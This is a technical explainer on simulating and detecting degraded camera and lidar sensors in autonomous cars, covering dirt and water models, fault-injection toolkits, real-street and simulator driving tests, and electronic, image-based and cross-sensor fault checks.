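Many fault filters simplify these optics. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* draws 15 to 150 dark spots with soft edges. Where spots overlap, it keeps the higher opacity, which prevents unrealistically black patches. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds dirt, water, scratches and haze to nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. Its published formula for dirt adds three layers of patches to the image and limits pixel values to between 0 and 255. Translucent mud reduces contrast everywhere it lies, but adding a layer only makes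 an area lighter or darker and preserves the contrast beneath it until pixels reach one of those limits.

Water drops need a different model because they refract light. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) treats a falling raindrop as a small spherical lens with a field of view of 165°. When a drop sits on the glass, a patch of bright sky can appear in the middle of the road. A program can imitate this by tracing the bent ray for each pixel in the drop and filling the pixel from the part of the scene that the ray reaches. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes models that do this for drops shaped like part of a sphere.

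A water drop can refract light from well outside the camera's normal view. A three-dimensional simulator can render that part of the scene, but a filter for recorded images can only estimate it. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* avoids the problem by using its dark spots for water as well as mud. Kumar and colleagues smear the image in one direction and lay droplet shapes over it, which reproduces the loss of sharpness but not the way a real drop can make sky appear in the wrong part of the image.

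### Generated dirt

Real dirt is more varied than hand-drawn masks, but collecting images of it is slow. Engineers at Valeo, a car parts supplier, soiled the lenses of fisheye cameras, had drivers take the cars out for a while, and then repeated the process. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) points out that this method never produces a clean version of the same image for comparison. The recordings became part of WoodScape, a research collection of fisheye images.

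Uřičář and colleagues used these images to train CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that learns to turn clean images into soiled ones and back. Training penalises the networks when an image converted one way and then back does not resemble the original, so it does not need matched pairs of clean and soiled images. The generated dirt often looked realistic, but CycleGAN also altered the clean parts of the picture.

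To prevent this, the researchers used a second network to make a mask of the dirt in the generated picture, then softened the mask's edges. CycleGAN worked at a quarter of the original width and height, so a third network enlarged the result. The researchers then blended this result into the original image using the transparency formula above, with the generated picture replacing the fixed colour. The clean areas stay unchanged, and the mask also serves as a label marking where the dirt is. The method produced Dirty WoodScape, a set of 10,000 images. It suits opaque dirt better than water.

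A more elaborate version, DirtyGAN, learns a compact numerical code for the shapes of dirt patches. Averaging the codes of two real patterns produces a new pattern between them, and a series of such averages can animate moving dirt.

People without experience of soiled cameras could not tell the generated images from real ones, and experts only sometimes could. For training a network to find dirt, the generated images were a useful addition to real ones but a poor replacement for them. Tested on 2,000 real soiled images, the network scored 73.95% after learning from 8,000 real images but only 47.41% after learning from 8,000 generated ones, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the generated images. It scored 91.71% after learning from both sets, compared with 78.20% when the researchers instead enlarged the real set by flipping images and changing their contrast.

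The real images have problems too. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) examines the 5,000 soiled WoodScape images that are public, out of an original 76,448. The images come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene, and the official split puts frames from one run into both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by recognising scenes from its training data. The paper also reports clear labelling errors in 685 images, ambiguous labels in 519 and inconsistent ones in about 1,375. If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half the public set.

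WoodScape divides each image into clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque areas, and some of the confusion arises because people disagree about the two middle classes. A simulator can produce a continuous mask without choosing between classes, but researchers still have to set cut-off values to compare the mask with the human labels.

Newer learned simulators can generate or transform whole driving scenes. *Learning from Rendering* (2025) creates images of extreme rain, using a physical model for the size, speed and position of the drops. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds wet surfaces and falling rain of adjustable intensity. Both simulate weather in front of the camera rather than water on its cover. A network trained only on pictures from clean cameras will normally reproduce a clean lens, so engineers would have to add the dirt afterwards or train on soiled footage too.

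### Before or after the image signal processor

Most fault filters alter the finished picture that leaves the image signal processor. Real blur and dirt give different results because they alter the light before it reaches the image sensor.

Blurring a finished picture with a filter makes the halo around a headlight too dim, because processors usually brighten shadows after the lens has mixed the light. For example, one pixel might show a headlight and its neighbour a dark road that sends 1% as much light. A common brightening curve (the light level to the power 1/2.2) encodes these pixels as 255 and 31. If a lens mixes their light equally before this step, both pixels come out at 187, but if a filter averages the encoded values, both come out at 143. The error grows if the headlight exceeds the camera's range, because the finished picture no longer shows how bright it was.

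A blur filter applied after the image sensor's noise has been added also smooths out that noise, which a badly focused lens would leave in place. Software trained on such pictures might learn to recognise blur by the lack of noise, and then miss real blur.

Order also matters for dead pixels. If a simulator adds one before the processor, the processor may repair it or spread it into a small coloured blotch. Adding it afterwards leaves a clean dot. It is safest to inject each fault where it would arise in a real camera: blur and dirt in the incoming light, dead pixels in the raw data, missing colours in the processor and lost rows in the transmission.

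Possenti and colleagues inject all their camera faults into finished images, because public collections supply images in that form and raw formats differ between cameras. This makes their filters easy to share, but the camera's settings cannot respond to the fault. If mud darkens half the view, a real camera may lengthen its exposure and make the clean half too bright. A filter on a recording cannot reproduce this, because the camera set its exposure while the lens was clean, but a closed-loop simulator can if it models the exposure control.

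### A dead camera

A camera can "die" in several ways, and a simulator has to treat them separately because the driving software receives something different each time.

| Version | What the software receives | What the tester has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Frames on time, with all pixels near zero | Whether faint noise remains |
| Frozen | The last good frame, repeated | Whether the timestamp keeps advancing |
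| Dropped | No frame for one or more cycles | How many frames are lost in a row |
| Delayed | Good frames from a short time ago | Whether the timestamp gives the time of capture or arrival |
| Corrupted | Frames with missing rows, missing blocks or scrambled values | Whether the damage stays in one place |
| Missing input | No camera stream at all | What the software uses in its place |

A frozen camera and a delayed one can begin with the same old picture, but the frozen picture falls further behind as the car moves. At 50 kilometres an hour, a constant delay of 0.4 seconds leaves the picture about 5.6 metres behind the car. The gap for a frozen picture starts small but grows by 1.4 metres every tenth of a second, reaching 28 metres after two seconds.

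The software can also turn one kind of camera failure into another. If the program reuses the last picture whenever a frame fails to arrive, a run of dropped frames becomes a freeze. The neural network processes a black frame as if it showed a very dark scene, while a missing input may stop the program or trigger a mode designed for fewer cameras. A test with black frames therefore does not show what happens when someone unplugs the cable.

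Some simulators pause the virtual world until the driving software responds, which can hide a delay. In that mode, a slow camera does no harm unless the simulator deliberately delivers an older frame.

The same fault name can also mean different things for different sensors. In the toolkit that Possenti and colleagues built, a "silent failure" of a camera repeats the last good frame, but a silent failure of a lidar or radar produces an empty scan. An experiment that compared silent failures across the three sensors would therefore not be testing the same fault in all of them.

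### Growing, flickering and clearing

To make dirt build up, a simulator can multiply the mask by a number that rises from 0 to 1. The rise might take an hour for a film of salt and a single frame for a splash. The pattern must stay in the same place on the image while the scene moves behind it. If a filter draws new mud for every frame, the mud flickers in a way real mud doesn't, which makes the fault too easy to detect.

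To imitate intermittent faults, a simulator needs to model how long each one lasts. One simple method gives a healthy camera a small chance of failing in each frame and a faulty camera a chance of recovering. At 10 frames per second, a camera with chances of 0.1% and 5% works for an average of 100 seconds, then fails for an average of two, so about 2% of its frames are bad. If the simulator instead chose 2% of frames independently, almost every fault would last a tenth of a second, which tracking software can easily bridge.

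Uřičář and colleagues include detergent foam among the things that soil a lens, so a realistic wash may briefly make the view worse before it improves, instead of simply fading the dirt out.

Testers also need a number for how bad the fault is at each moment. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its eight camera faults a mask that runs from 0 for an intact pixel to 1 for a destroyed one, and uses the mask's average as the severity. Mud that completely hides a fifth of the picture therefore scores 20%, the same as a haze that does 20% damage everywhere. The mud is far more dangerous if it covers the lane ahead, so testers should keep the whole mask as well as the average.

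### A shared toolkit

Possenti and colleagues have collected many such models in a free toolkit for altering recorded drives. It contains 94 routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Most have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Faults that are either present or absent, such as a crashed driver program, have no severity levels.

The user schedules faults in "bursts" of consecutive frames, either by listing them or by letting the toolkit place them at random. A fault can worsen from mild to extreme during a burst to imitate gradual ageing. Cracks and deposits keep the same pattern throughout a burst, while passing disturbances change from frame to frame. The toolkit can leave clean frames at the start and end of the recording for comparison.

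Each frame has a label giving the fault, the affected part and the severity. Researchers can use these labels as the correct answers when they test fault detection software. The toolkit also records the random numbers used to generate each pattern, so another team can recreate the damaged frame exactly.

A few of the routines use physical formulas. In the lidar fog model, an echo from distance *r* keeps a fraction exp(−2*σr*) of its strength, where *σ* describes the fog's density and equals 3.912 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, an echo from 10 metres away keeps 46% of its strength and one from 50 metres keeps 2%. Kumar and colleagues imitate fog by removing lidar points at random, so a nearby car loses the same share of its points as a distant one. The exponential model is more plausible for fog, although it was used only to grade severity, not to predict a lidar's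 range.

The other settings simply get stronger from one level to the next, so "severe" blur and "severe" banding may not be equally harmful, equally likely or equally far from normal. Possenti and colleagues advise treating the toolkit's results as evidence of how sensitive a system is, not as safety figures.

The toolkit also applies at most one fault to a frame, although nine of its routines are ready-made combinations of faults. It handles cameras, lidar and radar separately, so a user who wants to imitate a lorry's spray hitting all three has to schedule matching bursts. Several pictures of its lidar and radar faults may not be typical, because the researchers chose the most striking of 100 random patterns.

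### Checks against real cameras

The evidence that simulated faults resemble real ones is weaker than the variety of methods might suggest. Kumar and colleagues inspected their images by eye and measured how much they differed from the clean ones, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Light, moderate and heavy dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88. Three perception models also did worse on the altered images. Both measurements confirm that the filters degrade the images and that higher settings degrade them more. But random noise would also lower the score and make the models do worse, so these results provide little evidence that the simulated dirt resembles mud.

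Kumar and colleagues built one of their filters from real soiling patterns in WoodScape. They reduced each pattern to a mask of soiled and clean pixels, then blurred the image under the mask. This keeps the shapes of real dirt but doesn't reproduce how the dirt affects light. About 30% of the pixels in the public WoodScape images lie behind opaque dirt, but the filter turns opaque patches into haze. The researchers describe it as an imitation of subtle haze, and it lowered the similarity score by only 0.074. The patterns also come from fisheye cameras, which have different optics.

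Jakab and colleagues compared PSFs from their free ray-tracing software with those from Zemax OpticStudio, a commercial lens-design program, and found an average error of about 0.02. This supports the calculation but does not show how a manufactured lens behaves after years of heat and vibration. They acknowledge that their final images are not realistic, because the simulated pictures already had the distortion of a different lens.

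*Rain Beyond Streaks* relies on surveys of people and AI models to evaluate its rain images, along with a standard measure of how closely the overall statistics of a set of generated images match those of real ones. These methods can show that the rain looks right, but not that it hides a cyclist at the correct distance.

*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulates faults in spacecraft cameras without measurements of how severe they get. It sets the number of dust grains by trial, so that the darkening is noticeable and there are enough faults to analyse. This works for training a detector but does not estimate how dirty a lens gets in use. Ceccarelli and Secci tested 130 configurations of their camera failures rather than relying on a single guess. Testing such a wide range can show where performance collapses, but not how often a real camera gets that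 bad.

Matched pictures taken through clean and dirty glass would help, but they are scarce. Li and Cao (2025) report in *Seeing through Unclear Glass* that most AI methods for restoring pictures taken through dirty glass learned from synthetic dirt, and the few that used real pairs dealt only with raindrops. *Rainy screens* describes two precedents. One project photographed scenes through a sprayed pane and a clean one so that the pictures would line up. Another trained its software on synthetic dirt and tested it on real dirt on a pane.

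A laboratory could measure a mask directly by photographing a white card and a black card through the same glass, first clean and then muddy. Suppose a pixel's raw brightness is 240 for white and 20 for black through clean glass, and 100 and 34 through mud. The difference shrinks from 220 to 66, so 1 − *m* is 66/220 = 0.3 and *m* is 0.7. The mud adds 34 − 0.3 × 20 = 28 levels, so its brightness is 28/0.7 = 40. Repeating this for every pixel gives the full mask, and repeating it under different lighting shows how the mud's brightness changes. To measure blur, the laboratory could photograph a test chart before and after moving the lens a known distance.

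The decisive test would compare how the driving software performs on real and simulated faults. If a detector misses the same pedestrians through real mud as through simulated mud, the simulation is good enough for that detector, even if a person can tell the images apart. Of the camera experiments described here, the test by Uřičář and colleagues on 2,000 real soiled images comes closest, but their network detected dirt rather than pedestrians.

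## How much does a degraded sensor change the driving?

A sensor fault endangers people only if it changes what the car does. Researchers have measured that change on recorded images, in simulators and on a real street. A fault that looks harmless in one of these tests can end the drive in another.

### Six detectors and a simulated car

In an early comparison for cameras, Ceccarelli and Secci tested how well six object detectors, four using one camera and two using a stereo pair, found cars in about 500 images altered in 130 ways. They scored the detectors by average precision, which reflects both how many of the real cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

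Under strong blur, no detector scored above 60%. With a colour filter missing, most scored below 10%, although the outlines of the cars stayed intact. None of the detectors had trained on pictures with altered colours, which may explain the low scores. Lens flare lowered one detector's score by 32 points. Neither banding nor 500 dead pixels lowered any detector's score by more than about four points, and most scratches and patches of dirt changed the score by less than 5%.

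Ceccarelli and Secci tested the driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. At every step, a neural network received the car's speed and a small picture from the front camera, and plotted five points for the car to follow. The researchers ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 failures, 2,700 in all. A drive failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

The car had four collisions with clean images, five with a single dead pixel and six with banding. Black images, strong blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens did the most harm. The network had trained on some blurred and noisy images, but this evidently did not protect it against blur and noise this strong.

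The broken lens is the exception, since the detectors had coped with most scratches. Most collisions happened in turns, while on straight roads the car could usually still avoid the vehicle in front. A damaged image may therefore show a nearby car well enough but not the shape of the road. The comparison with the detectors is only rough, though, because the driving network used much smaller images and the researchers tested only one crack pattern on it.

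With a black image, the car sometimes reached a destination straight ahead only because nothing was in its way. Other drives ended without a collision because the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again. Counting only collisions would make such a car look safer than it is.

### Recorded drives and newer software

Several teams then built standard sets of image and lidar faults so that others could compare software on the same faults. In 2023, Dong and colleagues published a benchmark for three-dimensional object detection, with lidar faults that range from snow to missing points. *RoboBEV* (2023) covers networks that combine images from all of a car's cameras into a view from above. Its "Camera Crash" test permanently removes two, four or five cameras, and its "Frame Lost" test drops individual frames at random. An extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View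 Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), tests 33 models on eight types of corruption.

These benchmarks measure what the software perceives. Later ones also measure the path it plans for the next few seconds, usually by its distance from the human driver's path and by how often it would hit another road user. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the researchers replaced every camera image with a blank one. Their planner's average error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and its collision rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.83%. Because each plan covers only a few seconds, the 1.83% rate doesn't mean that a blind car would usually avoid a collision.

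Most corruption benchmarks alter the whole picture, but Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, varied the position of the damage. From recorded drives, they chose 691 moments when a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was in the car's path. They laid a dark, blurred disc over roughly 30% of the front camera's picture to imitate dirt. The disc hid the road user in one version, and the same disc lay off to the side in the other.

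The test covered three recent driving models built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. For one of them, AutoVLA, the share of plans that ended in a collision rose from 16.1% to 20.9% when the disc hid the road user. With the disc to the side, the share was 16.9%, and the difference from 16.1% is small enough to be chance. In 92% of the added collisions, the car would have travelled further than with a clean image, as though the hidden part of the road were empty.

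Another model, Qwen-Drive, planned a path about a metre shorter when the disc hid the road user, and its collision rate hardly changed by day. At night, despite the shorter path, hiding the road user raised the collision rate by nine percentage points compared with putting the same disc to the side.

Faults also did much less harm when they were brief. AutoVLA bases each plan on four pictures taken over 1.5 seconds. Strong glare over the road user in all four raised its collision rate to 20.9%. Glare in only the newest picture left the rate at 16.6%, close to normal, because the earlier pictures still showed the road user.

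Some of the study's results were less stable. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the first set of scenes but had no significant effect on either of the two models tested in a later set. Moderate glare away from the road user raised Qwen-Drive's rate by 2.8 points, so damage elsewhere in the picture can also increase collisions.

### Seventy-two faults and a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) moved testing from recordings to a public street in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They gathered 72 ways of altering sensor data, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. Many imitate real faults, such as defocus, raindrops or missing laser beams, but others, such as dotted lines drawn across the picture, have no obvious physical cause.

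The researchers tested two driving systems in the same Volkswagen Passat. The camera system is a small neural network that turns each image directly into a steering command. It is modelled on DAVE-2, a design from 2016, and was trained on 292,000 images recorded on 150 drives. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, first groups the lidar points into objects, then draws a box around each object, and finally plans a path past them.

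The first test used a 128-second recording. For the camera, the researchers compared the steering commands for altered and clean images. For the lidar, they counted how many of the original detections remained.

The second test replayed recorded data on the car's computers to check whether each alteration could run fast enough for live driving. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan. Five camera alterations and 11 lidar alterations took longer than this, at least at some strengths. One physics-based model of snow took about 36 seconds per scan. The researchers had written faster approximations of rain, fog and snow, and used those on the road.

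In the third test, the researchers altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 kilometres an hour along a street with parked cars jutting into the lane and no lane markings. They tried each alteration at full strength first, and weaker versions only if the car failed. They counted a collision when the car touched a static obstacle, such as a parked vehicle.

About 20 of the 36 camera alterations that ran fast enough did not stop the car even at full strength. The offline results poorly predicted which alterations would stop it. In the selection below, the offline error is the average squared change in the steering command, and strengths run from 1 to 5.

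| Camera alteration | Offline error | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Finished at strength 1, steered too erratically to start at 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Finished at 2, turned too little in a bend at 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at 5 |
| Image compression (JPEG) | 0.35 | Finished at 2, turned too sharply at 3 to 5 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 0.23 | Finished at 2, turned too sharply at 3 to 5 |
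| Defocus | 0.15 | Finished at 5 |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges | 0.10 | Finished at 4, collided at 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.07 | Finished at 5 |

The high-pass filter and defocus had similarly small offline errors, but only the filter led to a collision, after the car had covered 96% of the route. In most of the other failures with mild-looking camera faults, the car turned too sharply.

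Defocus was among the most harmful faults for Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated car, but the tasks differed. A network that follows a street at 20 kilometres an hour mostly needs large, nearby shapes, which survive blur, and the one tested did not have to handle traffic lights or crossing pedestrians. The two studies also set the blur strength differently, so neither shows that defocus is harmless or dangerous in general.

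Of three lidar faults, the one that removed the fewest detections caused collisions most often. Adding random noise to the points on detected vehicles left 97% of the detections in the recording, but the car collided at all three strengths of the fault. Removing points at random left 74%, and the car finished its drive even with the fault at full strength. Removing whole laser beams left 75%, and the car collided at two of the three strengths.

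Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the overall link between offline errors and driving failures with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are in the same order and 0 if there is no relation. The correlation between offline steering error and failure on the street was 0.56. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. A fault that causes larger errors offline is thus more likely to cause trouble on the road, but there are many exceptions.

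The researchers also compared the five worst camera results in each test, counting each strength of an alteration separately, and found no overlap. The correlation is a better summary, because the choice of the five worst is partly arbitrary. The 119 drives in this part of the study work out at about one per combination of alteration and strength, so most combinations have only a single pass-or-fail result, and more than 30 of the camera combinations failed.

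The study covers one car on one 450-metre street, with no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The steering network is far simpler than the software in a robotaxi and was trained on the same street. The speed was fixed, so neither system could slow down when its view got worse. Each combination was driven roughly once, so a single unlucky moment could decide the result. These limits make the list of harmful faults hard to apply to other cars, but they do less to weaken the finding that offline scores missed serious failures in this car.

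### Real mud and retraining

The same team then tested whether training on altered images helps. They made an altered copy of each training image, choosing the type and strength of the fault at random, and continued training the steering network on the originals and the copies. They drove the old and new versions of the network along the whole street in normal conditions, on a wet road, in low sun, with raindrops, and with mud on the windscreen.

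The original and retrained versions each had three runs in each condition. The original never finished with mud or raindrops. It completed 43% to 60% of the route with mud and 35% to 61% with raindrops. In low sun it collided every time, twice within the first 15% of the route. On the wet road it finished one of its three runs. The retrained version finished all its runs.

Three runs are too few to say how often the retrained car would fail in mud. But across the four difficult conditions, the retrained car finished all 12 of its runs and the original finished one of 12, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

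It is less clear why the retraining worked. The new version also steered more smoothly and kept closer to the normal path in good conditions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training. A third network, trained for just as long on only clean images, would have helped to separate the effect of extra training from that of the altered images. The altered images were often crude, which suggests that training faults can be useful without looking exactly like real ones.

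A network that passes a test with simulated faults may still fail with real ones. The original network had finished with simulated raindrops at full strength but failed every time with real ones. The simulated drops may have been too mild, although the earlier test with them also used a shorter part of the street.

Results on recorded drives are more mixed. In *RoCA* (2025), researchers trained a planner called SparseDrive on degraded images with known correct answers. Training on motion-blurred images cut the planner's collision rate in blur from 0.369% to 0.118%. Training on dark images brought its planned paths closer to those of the human drivers, but its collision rate in low light rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. With rates this low, a few scenes can change the result.

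Some software can also adapt during the drive. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adjust about 0.1% of a driving model's parameters as new images arrive, based on how uncertain the model is about what it perceives and whether the car's actual position matches the one the model predicted a moment earlier. In open-loop tests on one set of recordings, this recovered on average 36% of the path accuracy lost to severe corruption and 30% of the loss in collision performance. In open-loop tests on a second set, it recovered only 9% of the loss in a broader driving score. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the model had just one chance to adapt before each plan in the second test.

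### How small errors grow

A moving car adds up its steering errors. Suppose a fault makes the front wheels point half a degree too far to the left. If nothing corrects this, the car follows a gentle curve. After a distance *d*, it is off course by about

*y* = *δd*²/2*L*

where *δ* is the steering error in radians and *L* is the distance between the axles. With *L* at 2.8 metres, the car is 0.6 metres off course after 20 metres and 2.5 metres off after 40, which is enough to hit a parked car.

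If the error is still half a degree but switches between left and right with every frame, 30 times a second, a car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour drifts only about a centimetre over the same 40 metres. The offline score, average squared error, is the same in both cases.

In practice, the software detects when the car is off course and steers it back, unless the fault also interferes with the correction. The frosted-glass blur in the Passat may have allowed only a partial correction. Its offline error was low, but the car was farther from the normal path, on average, than in any other camera run that finished.

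A steering error also changes the camera's view, which can cause further steering errors. Most training pictures come from cars that a human is keeping on course, so when a car drifts a metre towards the kerb, its camera shows the street from an angle unfamiliar to the model. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cascading errors as a common weakness of models that do well in open-loop tests, where the model's output does not control the car.

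An average also doesn't show when errors happen. If a lidar loses 3% of its detections of a parked car over a 128-second recording, the losses could all fall within almost four seconds, while the Passat travels 21 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish from the detections and reappear, and suspect that these short gaps caused some of the collisions and unsteady paths. Even in successful lidar runs, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres, so the average was of little use as a warning.

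Open-loop tests can also exaggerate danger. AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of Guo and Song's scenes even with clean images, mostly because the human driver had stopped behind a stationary car and the model planned to keep moving. The typical collision came 4.5 seconds into a five-second plan. A car on the road would make several new plans in that time and might well brake. The rise to 20.9% when a road user was hidden shows that hiding it affected the plans, but does not predict how many more crashes would occur.

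Even without a sensor fault, a model with a larger path error can score higher in simulated driving. *Bridging Past and Future* compares several models on recordings and in a simulator. On the recordings, TCP-traj had an average path error of 1.70 metres, more than twice UniAD's 0.73 metres. In the closed-loop simulator test, TCP-traj scored 59.9 out of 100 and UniAD 45.8. This can happen because a path can differ from the human driver's and still be safe, and a small deviation in the wrong place can cause a crash.

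Measurements from inside the software have a similar weakness. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* compares how far a corrupted image shifts a model's internal representation with how far it shifts its hazard score. Some corruptions shift both together, but others change the hazard score while shifting the representation relatively little.

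### Closed-loop tests of current models

Simulators are the main place to test feedback without risking a real crash. The usual measure is the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions, red lights and other infractions. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, the best systems now score close to the maximum of 100 with working sensors; *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports 97.7.

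High scores with clean sensors are weak evidence of how well a car drives with damaged ones, and closed-loop results for sensor faults are still scarce. Guo and Song mention a benchmark from May 2026, Bench2Drive-Robust, that adds failed camera streams, errors in the car's own motion data and control delays. This is close to what the field needs, but the benchmark makes whole camera streams fail and doesn't vary where in the picture the damage falls.

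Delay experiments show how much feedback can magnify a fault. *SWIFT* (2026) describes a driving system that scored 75.6 on Bench2Drive when each command took effect 100 milliseconds after the camera image it was based on. Although the images were perfect, the score fell to 50.2 with a delay of 500 milliseconds and to 11.3 with a delay of one second, at which the car successfully completed fewer than 1% of the routes. A camera that delivers frames late would cause the same lag between image and action, but it might do less damage on its own, because the experiment also made the car hold its previous command during the delay.

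Tao and colleagues tested damaged sensors on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, averaging 1.5 kilometres. They corrupted every frame of a drive with a randomly chosen fault, such as mud, blur or a lost signal. TransFuser, an established model that combines camera and lidar, scored 32.1 with a faulty camera, 36.4 with a faulty lidar and 24.5 with both. The first two scores each varied by about seven points between runs, so they do not show that the camera matters more. The study mainly compared fusion methods and gives no score for TransFuser with clean sensors, so it is unknown how much the faults lowered the model's score.

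The benchmark's settings can also distort the results. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds that the default controller in Bench2Drive, which turns a planned path into steering and braking, can hide whether a model can correct its own drift or react to a sudden obstacle. The controller affects some models much more than others. This is a serious flaw for testing sensor faults, because drift is one of the main ways a slightly damaged image leads to a crash.

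With a faulty camera, TransFuser still completed 85% of the route on average, and its low driving score came mostly from infractions. It generally kept driving when it could no longer see properly, as did AutoVLA with its view blocked and the simulated car with the black image.

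## How does a car notice that it no longer sees well?

A driving model may keep driving when its view is blocked and give no warning, so the car needs other ways to detect the problem. Engineers distinguish detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from diagnosis, which identifies the sensor and the cause. Diagnosis matters because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a washer jet can remove mud from a lens but can't realign a lens that has slipped.

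### Electronic checks

The checks that need the least computation test only whether the data arrived properly, regardless of what the picture shows. The camera numbers each frame, and the receiving computer raises an alarm if a number repeats or goes missing. The camera also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from all the data in the frame. The computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means the data changed on the way. With a 32-bit checksum, randomly scrambled data would pass about once in 4.3 billion times.

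A timeout detects when a camera stops sending frames. At 30 frames a second, a new frame should arrive every 33 milliseconds, so the computer might treat the camera as lost after 100 milliseconds without one.

These checks quickly find loose connectors and crashed driver programs, with few false alarms. They cannot find damage that occurs before the camera numbers the frame and calculates the checksum. A blurred picture, or one taken through a half-muddy lens, has the right size, arrives on time and passes the checksum test, because the camera calculated the checksum from those same pixels. Gradual blur also doesn't produce a sudden change between frames.

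Some frozen pictures also go undetected. If the image processor stalls and resends its last picture with a new number, the count still rises normally. A counter on the image sensor chip, ahead of the processor, would reveal the repeat.

### Checks on the picture

Blur removes fine detail, so a program can look for it by measuring how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. One measure adds the brightness of the pixels to the left and right, subtracts twice the pixel's own brightness, and squares the result. At a sharp edge from 50 to 150, this gives 100² on each side of the jump, or 20,000 in total. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps of 20, only the two ends of the slope contribute, with 20² each, and the total is 800.

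The blur has cut the score by a factor of 25, but a sharp picture with one twenty-fifth as many edges would score the same. Railings and signs give a city street many edges, while an empty motorway has few. A fixed threshold that flags slight blur in the city would therefore raise false alarms on the motorway.

A program can judge a camera's focus better by comparing similar images, for example by scoring only lane markings at a known distance, or by comparing today's pictures with last month's from the same street. A program that continually resets its baseline from recent pictures will probably miss slow defocus, because the baseline shifts as the lens loses focus.

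A sharpness score averaged over the whole picture can miss a small patch of mud. If mud covers 2% of the picture, the score may fall by only about 2%, which is less than it changes when the car turns a corner, yet the mud may hide a cyclist. Scoring the picture in separate tiles makes the patch easier to find but creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 100 tiles has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of clean pictures will trigger at least one.

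A program can also detect dirt while the car is moving, because the scenery changes but the dirt stays in the same place on the image. It measures how much the brightness of each pixel varies over a minute or so. Suppose the brightness typically varies by 40 levels on a clean camera. It would vary by 12 behind mud that blocks 70% of the light and by 36 behind a film that blocks 10%, so the mud is easy to detect but the film is not. This method fails when the car is standing still, and it has to ignore areas that hardly change anyway, such as the bonnet or a clear sky.

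A blurred patch that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves is probably on the camera, whereas a haze that vanishes when the car turns was more likely glare. The car can also wash the lens to help find the cause. If the patch changes shape, it was dirt or water on the outside. If it doesn't, the cause may be a crack or moisture behind the glass.

Neural networks can learn to mark fouling, as the network trained on Valeo's soiled fisheye images did. They can pick up patterns that a sharpness score misses, but they depend on their training examples. Public recordings show few faults other than bad weather, and moisture inside the camera may be one of the faults they lack. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, reports that condensation can form between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras and that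 the car sometimes fails to detect it. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Comparison with other sensors or a map

If the radar tracks a car 80 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. A single disagreement is weak evidence of a camera fault, since the radar may have picked up a false echo. But if the camera used to detect vehicles at 80 metres and now detects them only within 50, its range has probably shrunk.

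When a car has only two sensors and they disagree, it can't tell which one is at fault. A third sensor can identify the faulty one, unless the same spray has affected two of them. Possenti and colleagues describe a system by Jin and colleagues that treats radar as a fault-free reference and uses it to diagnose corruption and misalignment in the camera and lidar. This assumption is reasonable in low sun but poor after a knock to the front bumper. The system also recognises only faults that its designers defined in advance.

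Sensor fusion can make diagnosis harder. Fusion software that gives less weight to suspicious data may keep the car's model of the road accurate, but it does not identify the faulty sensor or what is wrong with it. The car may then drive for weeks on its remaining good sensors and show no obvious symptoms until one of those fails too.

Comparing sensors works best for detecting misalignment, because each sensor's data look normal on their own. If the lidar and the camera consistently place lamp posts half a degree apart, which is about 15 pixels in the Boreas camera, one of them has moved. Researchers have developed programs that detect this kind of drift, caused by heat or vibration, while the car is driving.

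The car can also check its camera against a map. Suppose the camera normally recognises a certain type of road sign from 120 metres away, but today it recognises ten mapped signs in a row only from 60 metres. A lorry may have hidden one of them until the car got closer, but that is unlikely to explain all ten, so the camera is probably seeing less well. This method requires the car to know its own position, which it may partly work out with the same impaired camera. On an empty road with no signs, the map and the other sensors provide little to compare with the camera's view.

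### A model's own uncertainty

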